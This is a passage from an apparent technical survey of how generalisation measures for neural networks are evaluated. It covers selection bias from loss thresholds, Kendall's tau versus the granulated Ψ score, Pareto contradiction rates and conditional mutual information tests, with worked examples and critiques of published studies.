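Sharpness now appears to predict poor generalisation, although it had no relation to the gap among the networks the researcher trained. The same loss of runs can also hide a relation. If 140 of the 200 sharp networks had small gaps, only 30% of the sharp networks would have large gaps, against 50% of the flat ones. Losing 80 of those 140 leaves 60 sharp networks with small gaps and 60 with large ones, so the share with large gaps becomes 50% for both groups and the relation disappears.

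The size of the distortion depends on how many runs are lost. If 20 of the 400 networks were lost, all sharp with small gaps, the share of sharp networks with a large gap would rise from 50% to 56%. Jiang and colleagues lost a similar proportion, so selection probably had little effect on their averages, though it could still matter for a hyperparameter value at which many runs failed. Comparing networks that differ in one hyperparameter does not remove the problem, because a pair counts only if both runs succeed. If half of the runs fail at random, three quarters of the pairs are lost.

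Cheng and colleagues discarded many more. They kept networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less, to prevent incomplete training from distorting the gaps, and required at least 24 survivors from each sweep of at least 48 runs. Survival varied widely:

| Sweep | Kept | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, SGD, CIFAR-100 | 24 | 48 |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation, AdamW, CIFAR-100 | 28 | 48 |
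| ResNet18, SGD, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 48 |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, SGD, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 48 |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, SGD, CIFAR-10 | 58 | 60 |

The two WideResNet sweeps gave very different results. In the sweep that lost half its runs, a combination of sharpness and the size of the network's outputs wrongly ordered only 1.7% of the pairs of networks for which it made a prediction. In the sweep that lost one run, it wrongly ordered 31.3%. Discarding runs could have contributed to this difference, but so could normalisation, and the ResNet18 sweep had an error rate of only 1.5% even though it kept 58 of its 60 runs. Publishing the results for the discarded runs would help to separate these explanations.

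Discarding runs above a maximum loss also controls for fit less tightly than stopping every run at the same loss, because networks with losses of 0.01 and 0.0001 can both be kept.

### Comparisons that reverse without the threshold

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, show how much the threshold for keeping a run can matter. They trained networks of three architectures on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs each, then tested which measures identify the networks whose accuracy drops least from the training images to corrupted or perturbed test images. Their main analysis kept only the 9,682 of 12,975 runs with a training cross-entropy of 0.01 or less. They had not fixed this threshold in advance, and they repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with none.

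They scored each measure by its normalised regret, which is 0 if the measure picks the network with the smallest generalisation gap in a group and 1 if it picks the one with the largest.

| Way of choosing a network | Regret, loss of 0.01 or less | Regret, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best single measure, a form of sharpness | 0.132 | 0.071 |
| Norm- and margin-based measures, on average | 0.504 | 0.343 |
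| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.478 |

The norm- and margin-based measures did worse than random choice with the threshold and better without it. Nakai and colleagues also adjusted calibration error, the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy, to remove the part that training loss and training error could predict. This raised its regret by 0.101 with the threshold and lowered it by 0.162 without it. The best form of sharpness ranked first in both analyses, so that finding is more trustworthy.

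Despite this reversal, the analysis of all runs is not necessarily the correct one, because removing the threshold brings back the confound of unequal fit. A network that has learned little has low accuracy on both training and test images, so its gap is small, and a measure that favours such networks can score well. Nakai and colleagues warn that choosing the smallest gap can favour a network with lower accuracy. This may explain part of the improvement in the norm-based measures. Unexpectedly, though, choosing the network whose weights had moved least from their starting values remained worse than random choice, with a regret of 0.590. The analysis without a threshold also covers 28 groups of networks instead of 26, so the two sets of results are not based on exactly the same comparisons.

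The checks at nearby thresholds were much less informative. The adjusted calibration error still did worse than the original at 0.005 and 0.02, as it had at 0.01. But doubling the threshold to 0.02 readmitted only about a tenth of the excluded runs, so it could hardly have changed the conclusion. A sensitivity check needs to include thresholds that restore a large share of the excluded runs.

### Whether equal-loss networks represent practice

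One objection to keeping only runs that reach near-zero training loss is that much current training stops far from it. Large language models, for instance, see most of their training text only once or a few times. The rule also excludes many networks trained with data augmentation. A measure that ranks fully fitted networks well may do badly on networks whose training stopped earlier.

*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compares networks trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 images with networks trained once through 5 million images of the same kind, so both see the same number of examples. Their test errors stay close, even though the networks that reuse their data develop a large generalisation gap. On the paper's account, a network does well on new data mainly because it learns quickly from fresh examples. Differences in learning speed would then help explain generalisation, and a researcher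 who treats them only as a nuisance could miss this.

Equal loss is still the better starting point for a sweep meant to explain why networks with the same fit generalise differently, because a comparison at unequal loss also reflects how fast each network trains. To find out whether the results hold for partly trained networks, the researcher needs to check them at higher losses too. One way is to save each network's weights as its loss passes several levels, such as 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and to score every measure at each level. This needs no extra training runs, and it includes networks that reach 0.1 but never 0.01.

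### What to report

A paper on a sweep should give the stopping rule, the loss threshold, how the researchers estimated the loss and whether they chose the threshold before seeing the results. It should also give the number of discarded runs for each setting, because a total doesn't show whether the failures all came from one learning rate or depth. Cheng and colleagues list the runs they kept for each architecture and optimiser, and Jiang and colleagues plot the number of networks above 99% training accuracy for each hyperparameter value.

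A paper should report its main results at several thresholds for keeping runs, and with no threshold, as Nakai and colleagues did. If a measure's ranking changes, the paper should show the training accuracy of the runs added by loosening or removing the threshold, so that readers can see whether the measure identifies networks that generalise well or networks that barely trained.

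## Scoring a measure by how well it ranks networks

After training, each remaining network has a generalisation gap and a value of the measure under test. To find out how well the measure predicts the gap, researchers usually compare how the networks rank on each, rather than the values themselves. If one network has a larger gap than another, a good measure should also give it a larger value.

### Why researchers compare ranks

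Many measures come from generalisation bounds, most of which are too loose to give a useful estimate of the gap. For example, a bound might give 3,000% for a network with a gap of 12 points and 5,000% for one with a gap of 20. Both values are far too large, but they put the networks in the right order. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore test whether bounds rank networks correctly. They point out that any increasing transformation of a measure, such as taking its logarithm or multiplying it by 1,000, preserves the order. This means a researcher can drop a bound's constants before scoring it, as long as they are the same for every network. Dropping a factor that depends on depth can change the order of networks with different depths.

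The researcher also has to orient the measure so that larger values predict larger gaps. A wide margin should go with a small gap, so *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* uses the negative of the average margin. Signs are easy to get wrong. For example, Jiang and colleagues report a score of 0.121 for the inverse of the margin in their main results and −0.121 in their full results.

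Ranking ignores how much the generalisation gaps differ, so a pair of networks whose gaps differ by 0.1 points counts as much as a pair whose gaps differ by 10. Researchers who want to predict the size of the gap use regression instead, as in the work on DEMOGEN.

### Kendall's tau

Suppose there are $n$ networks, and network $a$ has measure $\mu_a$ and gap $g_a$. Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \operatorname{sign}(\mu_a - \mu_b)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_a - g_b)$$

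where the sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A pair of networks contributes 1 if the measure and the gap put them in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Tau is the average over all pairs, or the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.5 means that a quarter of the pairs are wrong.

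The following hypothetical grid has three depths and three learning rates. Each cell gives the generalisation gap in points, followed by the value of a measure.

| Depth | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.032 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | gap 20, measure 7 | gap 19, measure 8 | gap 18, measure 9 |
| 4 | gap 16, measure 4 | gap 15, measure 5 | gap 14, measure 6 |
| 8 | gap 12, measure 1 | gap 11, measure 2 | gap 10, measure 3 |

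Nine networks form 36 pairs. In 27 pairs the depths differ, and the deeper network always has both the smaller gap and the smaller measure, whatever the learning rates. The measure gets all 27 right. In the other nine pairs the depth is the same and only the learning rate differs. A higher learning rate lowers the gap but raises the measure, so the measure gets all nine wrong. Therefore

$$\tau = \frac{27 - 9}{36} = 0.5.$$

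That looks like a respectable score for a measure that gets the effect of the learning rate backwards every time.

### The granulated score

Jiang and colleagues introduced the granulated Kendall score to expose failures of this kind. For each hyperparameter $i$, the researcher sorts the networks into groups that differ only in that hyperparameter, computes tau within each group and averages over the groups:

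$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}_i} \tau(G)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_i$ is the set of groups and $m_i$ is the number of them. The overall score is the average over all $n$ hyperparameters:

$$\Psi = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i$$

The example has three groups for depth, one at each learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, the gaps are 20, 16 and 12 and the measures are 7, 4 and 1, so tau is 1. Tau is also 1 in the other two groups. There are three groups for the learning rate, one at each depth. At depth 2, the gaps are 20, 19 and 18 and the measures are 7, 8 and 9, so tau is −1, as it is in the other two groups. Ψ is the average of the scores for depth and learning rate, 1 and −1, so it is 0.

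### Why pooled scores mislead

Pooling all pairs into one tau gives most of the weight to pairs that differ in several settings at once. In the example, 18 of the 27 correct pairs differ in both depth and learning rate. Depth has the larger effect on both the gap and the measure, so it determines the order of all 18, which hides the measure's failure on the learning rate.

The problem grows with the number of hyperparameters. A grid with five hyperparameters and three values each (3<sup>5</sup>) has 243 networks and 29,403 pairs:

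| Number of settings that differ | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,215 | 4.1% |
| 2 | 4,860 | 16.5% |
| 3 | 9,720 | 33.1% |
| 4 | 9,720 | 33.1% |
| 5 | 3,888 | 13.2% |

Only the 1,215 pairs in the first row show the effect of changing one setting while the rest stay fixed. In the full grid of 2,187 networks, such pairs make up 0.6% of all pairs.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a measure that tracks depth perfectly but is otherwise random. It explains nothing about why networks of the same depth generalise differently, yet it would reach a tau of 0.362 in their CIFAR-10 grid. Its Ψ would be only 0.11, because it scores high on one of the seven hyperparameters. On SVHN, ordering the networks by depth alone gives a tau of 0.624, higher than the 0.568 for the measure with the highest Ψ, a form of sharpness.

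Small changes to a formula can also greatly change the pooled score, tau. Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of a measure based on the Frobenius norm of each layer (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The two versions have the same scores along six hyperparameters, but along depth the first scores −0.909 and the second 0.913. Switching from the first to the second raises Ψ from 0.117 to 0.378 and tau from −0.297 to 0.418, so tau rises nearly three times as much as Ψ.

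Nakai and colleagues also avoid computing a single correlation over all runs, because large changes in architecture or hyperparameters can dominate it. They use Ψ to screen measures, and score each one separately against the ordinary generalisation gap and the gaps on corrupted and perturbed images.

### What counts as a good score

Even a perfect theory would not reach a Ψ of 1 in a real sweep, since some differences between networks are noise. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues therefore use a "noisy oracle", which ranks networks by their true gap plus random noise. Its Ψ is 0.487 with noise of 0.02 and 0.256 with noise of 0.05.

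In the nine-network example, noise of two points would reverse the order of two networks 36% of the time if their gaps differ by one point, and 8% of the time if they differ by four. The oracle's expected Ψ there is 0.63, and its expected tau is 0.74. Tau is higher because it includes many pairs of networks that differ in depth and have gaps that are far apart.

| Ranking of the CIFAR-10 networks | Tau | Ψ |
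|---|---|---|
| True gap plus noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| True gap plus noise of 0.05 | 0.438 | 0.256 |
| Best measure by Ψ, a form of sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Depth only | 0.362 | 0.11 |

The best measure narrowly beats the oracle with noise of 0.02 on Ψ but falls far behind it on tau. It predicts the effect of changing one hyperparameter well but is much worse at comparing networks that differ in many. The oracle's errors are random and would cancel out over repeated draws of the noise, while a measure may misrank the same networks every time.

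The usual expectations about each hyperparameter, such as that more dropout gives a smaller gap, provide a second reference point. A researcher can combine these rules of thumb by ranking each network from 1 to 3 on every hyperparameter, according to the gap that the rule predicts, and adding up the seven ranks. The sum orders two networks that differ in one setting as the rule for that setting predicts, so its Ψ is the average of the seven rules' scores. With the scores in Jiang and colleagues' main results, that average is 0.588, higher than the Ψ of any measure they tested on CIFAR-10. With their full results it is 0.402, because the score for batch size appears there as −0.652 instead of 0.652. Only two measures, both forms of sharpness, score above 0.402.

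This doesn't make the rules a better explanation, because practitioners learned them from test results and they contain no information about the solution training found. But they can reach a high Ψ without using the weights, so a measure with a Ψ of 0.5 may mostly reflect the hyperparameter settings. Jiang and colleagues address this separately, with conditional mutual information.

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* includes a baseline of the same kind. Its metanetworks take the weights of other networks as input and predict their accuracy, including at widths absent from the metanetworks' training data. The baseline uses 200 networks at each width, with the same set of hyperparameter draws at every width. It ranks the wide networks by their hyperparameters alone, assuming that the settings that work best at the training width will also work best at the new one. A metanetwork has to beat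 this ranking before anyone can conclude that using the wide networks' weights helped.

A measure that assigns random values has an expected Ψ of zero, with a spread that depends on the size of the grid. For three networks in random order, tau has a standard deviation of 0.64. Averaging tau over the 729 groups for one hyperparameter in the grid of 2,187 networks reduces this to 0.024, and the standard deviation of Ψ is about 0.009. In the nine-network grid, these two standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.26, so a Ψ of 0.3 there could easily be due to chance.

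*Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which uses the same score, reports much smaller standard errors of 0.00056 for each of four hyperparameters, 0.000484 for data augmentation and 0.00011 for Ψ. These figures look like variances. Five variances of that size give a variance of 0.00011 for the average, which matches the figure for Ψ. Five standard errors of that size would give 0.00024. The square roots of the reported figures, about 0.02 for one hyperparameter and 0.01 for Ψ, are also close to the figures for the large grid.

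### What Ψ still hides

Ψ gives every hyperparameter the same weight, however much it matters. In the nine-network example, depth changes the gap by eight points and the learning rate changes it by two, yet a perfect score on one cancels a complete failure on the other. On Jiang and colleagues' grid, Ψ gives width a weight of one seventh, the same as dropout, although width has a small and inconsistent effect. Even the oracle with noise of 0.02 reaches only 0.360 along width, compared with 0.717 along depth, so a score of 0.3 is good for width and poor for depth. The weights also depend on which hyperparameters are included. Five of the seven concern training and two concern architecture, and adding an eighth would reduce depth's weight from a seventh to an eighth. Papers should therefore report the measure's score along each hyperparameter next to the oracle's score for the same hyperparameter.

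A measure scores zero along any hyperparameter that does not affect its value, because all the networks being compared are tied. The number of parameters does not change with the batch size, dropout, learning rate, optimiser or weight decay, so it scores zero along those five. It scores −0.909 along depth and −0.171 along width, and the average over all seven is −0.154. A measure can also score zero by ranking every pair of networks and getting half of them wrong, and Ψ does not distinguish this from a tie.

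There are two common versions of tau, and they handle ties differently. The formula above is tau-a, which counts tied pairs in the denominator although they contribute nothing to the numerator. The other version, tau-b, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{A - D}{\sqrt{N - T_\mu}\,\sqrt{N - T_g}}$$

where $A$ and $D$ count the pairs that agree and disagree, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $T_\mu$ and $T_g$ count the pairs tied on the measure and on the gap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, warns that tau-a may underestimate the correlation when there are ties. If a measure orders the nine example networks correctly by depth and ignores the learning rate, 27 pairs agree and nine are tied. Tau-a is 27/36 = 0.75, but tau-b is 27/√(27 × 36) = 0.87. Along the learning rate every pair is tied, so tau-b is 0/0 and has no value, while tau-a is zero. Nakai and colleagues use tau-a and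 *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* uses tau-b, so readers should check the version before comparing scores across papers.

Ψ also ignores how changes in different settings trade off against one another. Suppose a second measure gives the nine networks these values:

| Depth | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.032 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

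The measure falls with depth and with the learning rate, as the gap does, so Ψ is 1. But the measure changes far more with the learning rate than with depth, while the gap changes far more with depth. When one network is deeper and the other has the higher learning rate, the deeper one always has the smaller gap, but the measure is always lower for the other. The measure therefore ranks all nine such pairs wrongly. It ranks the remaining 27 correctly, which gives a tau of 0.5, the same as for the first measure, whose Ψ was 0.

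Both scores are needed, because Ψ better shows whether a measure responds correctly to a single change, while tau shows whether it can also order networks that differ in several settings. Someone might need to choose, for example, between a deep network with a low learning rate and a shallow one with a high learning rate. Jiang and colleagues found that the Fisher–Rao metric, a norm-based measure, had a somewhat higher Ψ (0.154) than tau (0.078). They suggest that it may capture changes to one hyperparameter but not the interactions between hyperparameters.

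A measure can have a high average score and still be wrong more often than right along one hyperparameter. One of Jiang and colleagues' sharpness measures has a Ψ of 0.398, among the highest in the study, but scores −0.359 along dropout. Since the share of wrong comparisons is (1 − score)/2 when there are no ties, the measure is wrong in 30% of single-setting comparisons overall and in 68% of those that vary dropout. The scores along each hyperparameter are averages too. A score of 0.33 could mean that the measure is weak everywhere, with a tau of 0.33 in every group, or that it ranks the networks perfectly in two thirds of the groups and in exactly the reverse order in the rest.

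Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaging for this reason. They argue that a theory should predict well across all the settings under study, so they score each measure by its worst result, called the robust sign-error.

### Scoring two measures together

Some theories involve two quantities. PAC-Bayes bounds, for example, depend on both sharpness and a measure of complexity, such as the size of the weights. Tau and Ψ need one number per network, so a researcher has to combine the two with a formula, and a poor score may be due to the formula rather than the theory. Cheng and colleagues avoid choosing a formula by using only the claim that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another should have a smaller gap.

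Two networks form a candidate pair when one of them is lower on both measures. The pair is contradictory if that network has the larger gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is

$$\text{PCR} = \frac{\text{number of contradictory pairs}}{\text{number of candidate pairs}}$$

and lower is better. A pair in which one network is sharper and the other more complex does not count, because without a formula the theory makes no prediction about it.

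In the nine-network example, each of the two measures is wrong on nine of the 36 pairs, or 25%, but on different pairs. The first fails when only the learning rate differs, and the second when the deeper network has the lower learning rate. They agree on the other 18 pairs and are right about all of them, so the Pareto contradiction rate is 0%, though it covers only half the pairs. Combining the measures in a formula could have introduced errors. For example, adding ten times the second measure to the first gives the same order as the second alone, with its nine errors.

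Coverage can be much lower than half in practice. Cheng and colleagues also report the error rate of each measure alone, over all pairs, and these figures are enough to work out the coverage. If the two measures alone are wrong on shares $a$ and $b$ of all pairs, the contradiction rate is $r$ and there are no ties, then the share of pairs that are candidates is

$$K = \frac{1 - a - b}{1 - 2r}.$$

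For the 30 ResNet18 networks trained with SGD on CIFAR-10, this scoring method gives very different results for two sharpness measures, each combined with the function norm. The function norm is the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

| Sharpness measure | Wrong alone | Contradiction rate with function norm | Share of pairs covered | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature at the trained weights | 55.4% | 1.2% | 19% | 0.48 |
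| Rise in loss under larger perturbations | 13.3% | 1.5% | 63% | 0.95 |

The function norm alone is wrong on 25.7% of pairs. R² is the share of the variation in the gap that a linear regression on the two measures explains. The two rows have nearly equal contradiction rates, with the first slightly lower. But the sharpness measure in the first row does worse than a coin flip on its own, and the row's 1.2% rate comes from one error in predictions for about 84 of the 435 pairs. The second row has four errors in predictions for about 274 pairs, which is far better evidence.

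Cheng and colleagues interpret a low contradiction rate with a low R² as a sign that the measures order the networks well but the relationship is probably not linear. Low coverage could also explain this combination, so a paper that reports the rate should also give the number of candidate pairs.

The contradiction rate also pools all networks in a sweep, so most candidate pairs differ in several settings. A hyperparameter that changes both measures and the gap could then produce a low rate even if neither measure explains the gap. Counting only candidate pairs that differ in one setting, which is Ψ's main safeguard, would reduce this risk but leave fewer pairs.

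This makes the rate hard to compare with earlier scores. Cheng and colleagues contrast their results with the Ψ of 0.360 and 0.398 that Jiang and colleagues found for two formulas combining sharpness with a norm. Those scores correspond to errors in 32% and 30% of comparisons, while the best pairs of measures in several of the newer sweeps had error rates of 1–3%. Part of the improvement may come from dropping the formula, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. But the newer rates leave out pairs of networks on which the two measures disagree, come from different networks and use the gap in loss rather than in error.

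The Pareto contradiction rate is better when a theory involves two quantities without specifying how to weigh them, and the goal is to check whether the predictions it does make are right. Ψ is better for comparing single measures or checking the effect of one hyperparameter at a time. Neither is well suited to choosing the best of several networks, because the contradiction rate skips some comparisons and Ψ leaves out every pair that differs in more than one setting. Tau, or a direct test of which network the measure ranks best, is more informative for that choice.

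## Testing whether a hyperparameter explains the correlation

A high Ψ means the measure and the gap usually move in the same direction when one hyperparameter changes, but that hyperparameter may be a common cause of both. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the measure still predicts the gap once the networks' hyperparameters are known.

### Two causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Jiang and colleagues want to distinguish two graphs:

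- **Hyperparameter → measure → gap.** A change in the hyperparameter lowers the measure, and the lower measure makes the gap smaller.
- **Measure ← hyperparameter → gap.** The change lowers both, but the measure has no effect on the gap.

The graphs differ in whether an arrow joins the measure to the gap. To look for that arrow, Jiang and colleagues borrowed from the Inductive Causation algorithm, which Verma and Pearl (1990) developed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* to recover causal graphs from statistical data.

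The algorithm relies on conditional independence. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one gives no information about the other. In the graph without an arrow from the measure to the gap, a single hyperparameter produces the whole correlation between them, so the correlation disappears among networks with the same value of that hyperparameter.

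For each pair of variables, the algorithm searches for a set of other variables that makes the two independent. If it finds none, it links the pair. It then works out the direction of some links. Suppose *a* and *c* are not linked, but both are linked to *b*. If *a* and *c* are independent until *b* is known, and dependent afterwards, then both must be causes of *b*. Otherwise the data fit *a* → *b* → *c*, the reverse chain, or *b* as a common cause of *a* and *c*, and independence tests cannot distinguish these three cases.

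A link is weaker evidence of causation than an arrow. Verma and Pearl allow for unrecorded causes, and two variables that share one stay linked whatever else the researcher holds fixed. In a sweep, the researcher sets the hyperparameters, so neither the measure nor the gap can cause them. But a link between the measure and the gap could still come from something outside the list of hyperparameters, such as how far below the loss threshold a run happened to stop.

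### The conditional mutual information score

Jiang and colleagues use only the algorithm's search for a separating set, and apply it only to the measure and the gap. They work with pairs of networks. For networks $a$ and $b$, let $V_\mu$ be the sign of $\mu_a - \mu_b$ and $V_g$ the sign of $g_a - g_b$. Let $S$ be a set of hyperparameters and $U_S$ their values. The conditional mutual information is

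$$I(V_\mu, V_g \mid U_S) = \sum_{u} p(u) \sum_{V_\mu, V_g} p(V_\mu, V_g \mid u)\,\log_2 \frac{p(V_\mu, V_g \mid u)}{p(V_\mu \mid u)\,p(V_g \mid u)}$$

where $u$ runs over the possible values of $U_S$. It measures how much the order of two networks on the measure reveals about their order on the gap, when the hyperparameters in $S$ are already known. It is zero if the two orders are independent given those values.

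The most that anything can reveal about the order of the gaps is the uncertainty that remains once $U_S$ is known:

$$H(V_g \mid U_S) = -\sum_{u} p(u) \sum_{V_g} p(V_g \mid u)\,\log_2 p(V_g \mid u).$$

Dividing the mutual information by this entropy gives a score from 0 to 1. The algorithm would drop the link if any set $S$ brought the score to zero, so the final score is the smallest one found:

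$$\mathcal{K}(\mu) = \min_{|S| \le 2} \frac{I(V_\mu, V_g \mid U_S)}{H(V_g \mid U_S)}.$$

With seven hyperparameters there are 29 sets of at most two: the empty set, seven single hyperparameters and 21 pairs. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two to save computation.

The test works as intended for parameter count. In the CIFAR-10 grid, parameter count scores 0.020 when no hyperparameters are fixed. Depth and width together determine the number of parameters, so the count adds no information once both are fixed, and its final score is exactly zero.

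Jiang and colleagues say only that a larger score makes a causal arrow more likely. Later users have interpreted the score more strongly. For example, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* takes a score of 1 to mean "a strong possibility of a causal relationship".

### The score for the nine example networks

In the nine-network grid used earlier to compare tau and Ψ, the generalisation gap falls with both depth and learning rate. Of the two measures in that example, the first falls with depth but rises with learning rate. The second falls with both, but far too steeply with learning rate. Each measure orders 27 of the 36 pairs of networks correctly.

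In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) describe a simple way to group networks for this test. To hold depth fixed, they compare only networks of the same depth. They used this method to rank entries in a contest on predicting generalisation.

With nothing fixed, the measure and the gap agree on three quarters of the pairs. Counting each pair in both orders, the signs are both positive in 37.5% of cases and both negative in 37.5%, and they differ in the remaining 25%. The mutual information is therefore

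$$0.75 \log_2 \frac{0.375}{0.25} + 0.25 \log_2 \frac{0.125}{0.25} \approx 0.19.$$

The entropy of the gap's sign is 1 bit, so the normalised score is also 0.19.

| Held fixed | Pairs compared | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 27 right, score 0.19 | 27 right, score 0.19 |
| Depth | 9 | 0 right, score 1 | 9 right, score 1 |
| Learning rate | 9 | 9 right, score 1 | 9 right, score 1 |
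| Both | 0 | none | none |

Both measures have a final score of 0.19, although Ψ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. At a fixed depth, the first measure orders every pair wrongly but still scores 1, because you can recover the order of the gaps as fully from a measure that is always wrong as from one that is always right.

Jiang and colleagues originally grouped pairs differently, recording the hyperparameter values of both networks and keeping pairs whose values differ. With the learning rates known, the first measure would score about 0.5 instead of 1. The minimum would still be 0.19, because the lowest score comes from the comparison with no hyperparameters fixed.

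### High scores for measures that rank networks backwards

The same thing happens with real measures. With nothing fixed and no ties, the score depends only on the share of pairs in the wrong order, $q = (1-\tau)/2$:

$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

Swapping $q$ and $1-q$ leaves this unchanged, so a tau of −0.5 and a tau of 0.5 give the same score.

Some of the measures in the CIFAR-10 grid come from a bound based on the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. According to the theory, larger values of these measures should go with a larger gap, but in the grid they went with a smaller gap along all seven hyperparameters.

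| Measure | Tau | Ψ | Score, nothing fixed | Score, depth known | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound, weights measured from their starting values | −0.576 | −0.508 | 0.254 | 0.118 | 0.056 |
| Spectral bound, weights measured from zero | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.219 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.174 | 0.142 | 0.054 |
| True gap plus noise of 0.05 | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.050 |

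The spectral bound in the top row has the highest final score of any real measure in the study. Jiang and colleagues explain that the score does not depend on the direction of the correlation, and argue that the spectral measure is still informative about generalisation. They observe that much of its predictive power comes from tracking depth, since its score falls by more than half once depth is known.

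A measure can be informative and still contradict the theory behind it. In theory, the spectral bound should be higher for networks that generalise worse, but it is highest for those that generalise better. Anyone using the score should therefore also report the sign of the correlation in each group, and count a group with the wrong sign as a failure.

The published final scores may also be slightly too low. For the spectral bound measured from zero, the normalised score with depth known is 0.0808 and the entropy is 0.8308. Their product is 0.0671, which Jiang and colleagues report as the minimum over single hyperparameters. The figures for the best sharpness measure match in the same way, so the reported minima seem to be unnormalised. If the final scores are too, comparisons between measures with scores as close as 0.056 and 0.054 are unreliable.

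### What the test assumes

Jiang and colleagues make three assumptions that a sweep can partly check.

The test assumes that hyperparameters affect generalisation only by changing some measure. They do affect the generalisation gap only through the trained network and its data, but no single measure has to account for the whole effect. If one did, then among networks with the same value of that measure, the hyperparameters would not help predict the gap any further. The test never checks this, and the best sharpness measure would probably fail such a check. More dropout nearly always gives a smaller gap in the grid, yet this measure scores only 0.148 among networks that differ in dropout. Dropout must therefore reduce the gap largely through something else.

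If the pool contained a measure that fully explained generalisation, that measure would score about as well as the generalisation gap itself. The true gap has a final score of 0.288 with noise of 0.01 (one percentage point) and 0.164 with noise of 0.02. No measure in the study scores above 0.056, which is roughly the score of the true gap with noise of 0.05. The pool therefore probably contains partial explanations at best.

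The most damaging assumption is that fixing two hyperparameters is enough to rule out hyperparameters as the explanation for a correlation. Consider a hypothetical grid of three hyperparameters, each with two values, in which all three affect the generalisation gap. Someone gives each of the eight networks a serial number computed from its settings, with larger numbers for larger gaps. The serial number cannot affect generalisation. But if the researcher fixes any two hyperparameters, the third still changes both the number and the gap, so the number orders every pair correctly and gets a final score of 1.

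If a researcher fixes two of the seven hyperparameters in a grid, the other five can still act as common causes. The sum of rules of thumb described earlier, which ranks networks using only their settings, would therefore keep much of its score.

### The objections of Dziugaite and colleagues

Dziugaite and colleagues point out in an appendix that if more than two hyperparameters affect both the measure and the generalisation gap, fixing two leaves the others free to produce a correlation. A positive score therefore does not establish that the measure affects the gap. Fixing all the hyperparameters does not help, because the score is then zero for every measure, which wrongly suggests that no measure has any effect.

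The collapse occurs because, with one run at each setting, the settings determine the network and therefore both signs, which leaves no uncertainty for the measure to reduce. Verma and Pearl had noted that their graphs cannot fully represent variables that are exact functions of others, and a sweep with one run per setting consists almost entirely of such variables. They also warned that the number of samples needed for a reliable independence test grows exponentially with the number of variables held fixed. In the grid of 2,187 networks, fixing two hyperparameters leaves groups of 243, and fixing six leaves groups of three.

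Dziugaite and colleagues' objection to averaging also applies to this score. The score is a minimum over sets of hyperparameters, but for each set it averages over all values of the hyperparameters. A measure that works at depths of two and four but fails at eight could still score well when the set includes depth.

Two of these critics, Dziugaite and Roy, also helped organise the 2020 competition, along with Jiang and Neyshabur. Jiang, Foret and colleagues ranked the entries only by conditional mutual information, which they called more principled than Ψ. For practical reasons, they kept a limit on the number of hyperparameters held fixed, and they did not address common causes outside the set. The competition suggests that people on both sides considered the score useful for ranking measures, which is a weaker claim than that it detects causes.

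### Using seeds to fix every hyperparameter

A researcher who trains several networks at each setting can fix every hyperparameter without the score collapsing. The remaining differences between networks then come from their seeds.

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, did this for a measure of how irregular the path of the weights is. They trained each network until it converged, continued for another 5,000 steps, and computed a fractal dimension from the weights over those steps. In one version, the distance between two points is the ordinary distance between the weights, and in the other it is the average difference in loss on the training examples. Their grid has six learning rates and six batch sizes, with ten seeds per setting on MNIST and a dataset of Californian house prices.

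On MNIST, the measure did very well on the earlier scores, but the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which contains no information about the trained network, predicted the gap just as well. For a seven-layer network, Ψ was 0.88 for the ordinary version of the measure, 0.90 for the loss-based version and −0.91 for the ratio. The ratio's Ψ is negative because the gap tended to shrink as the ratio grew.

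Tan and colleagues then fixed the batch size and calculated the conditional mutual information given the learning rate, so no hyperparameter in the grid was free to vary. To see how large a score chance could produce, they repeatedly shuffled the values among networks with the same learning rate, recalculated the score each time and compared the real score with the shuffled ones. They ran 24 tests for each dataset, covering two architectures, two versions of the measure and six batch sizes.

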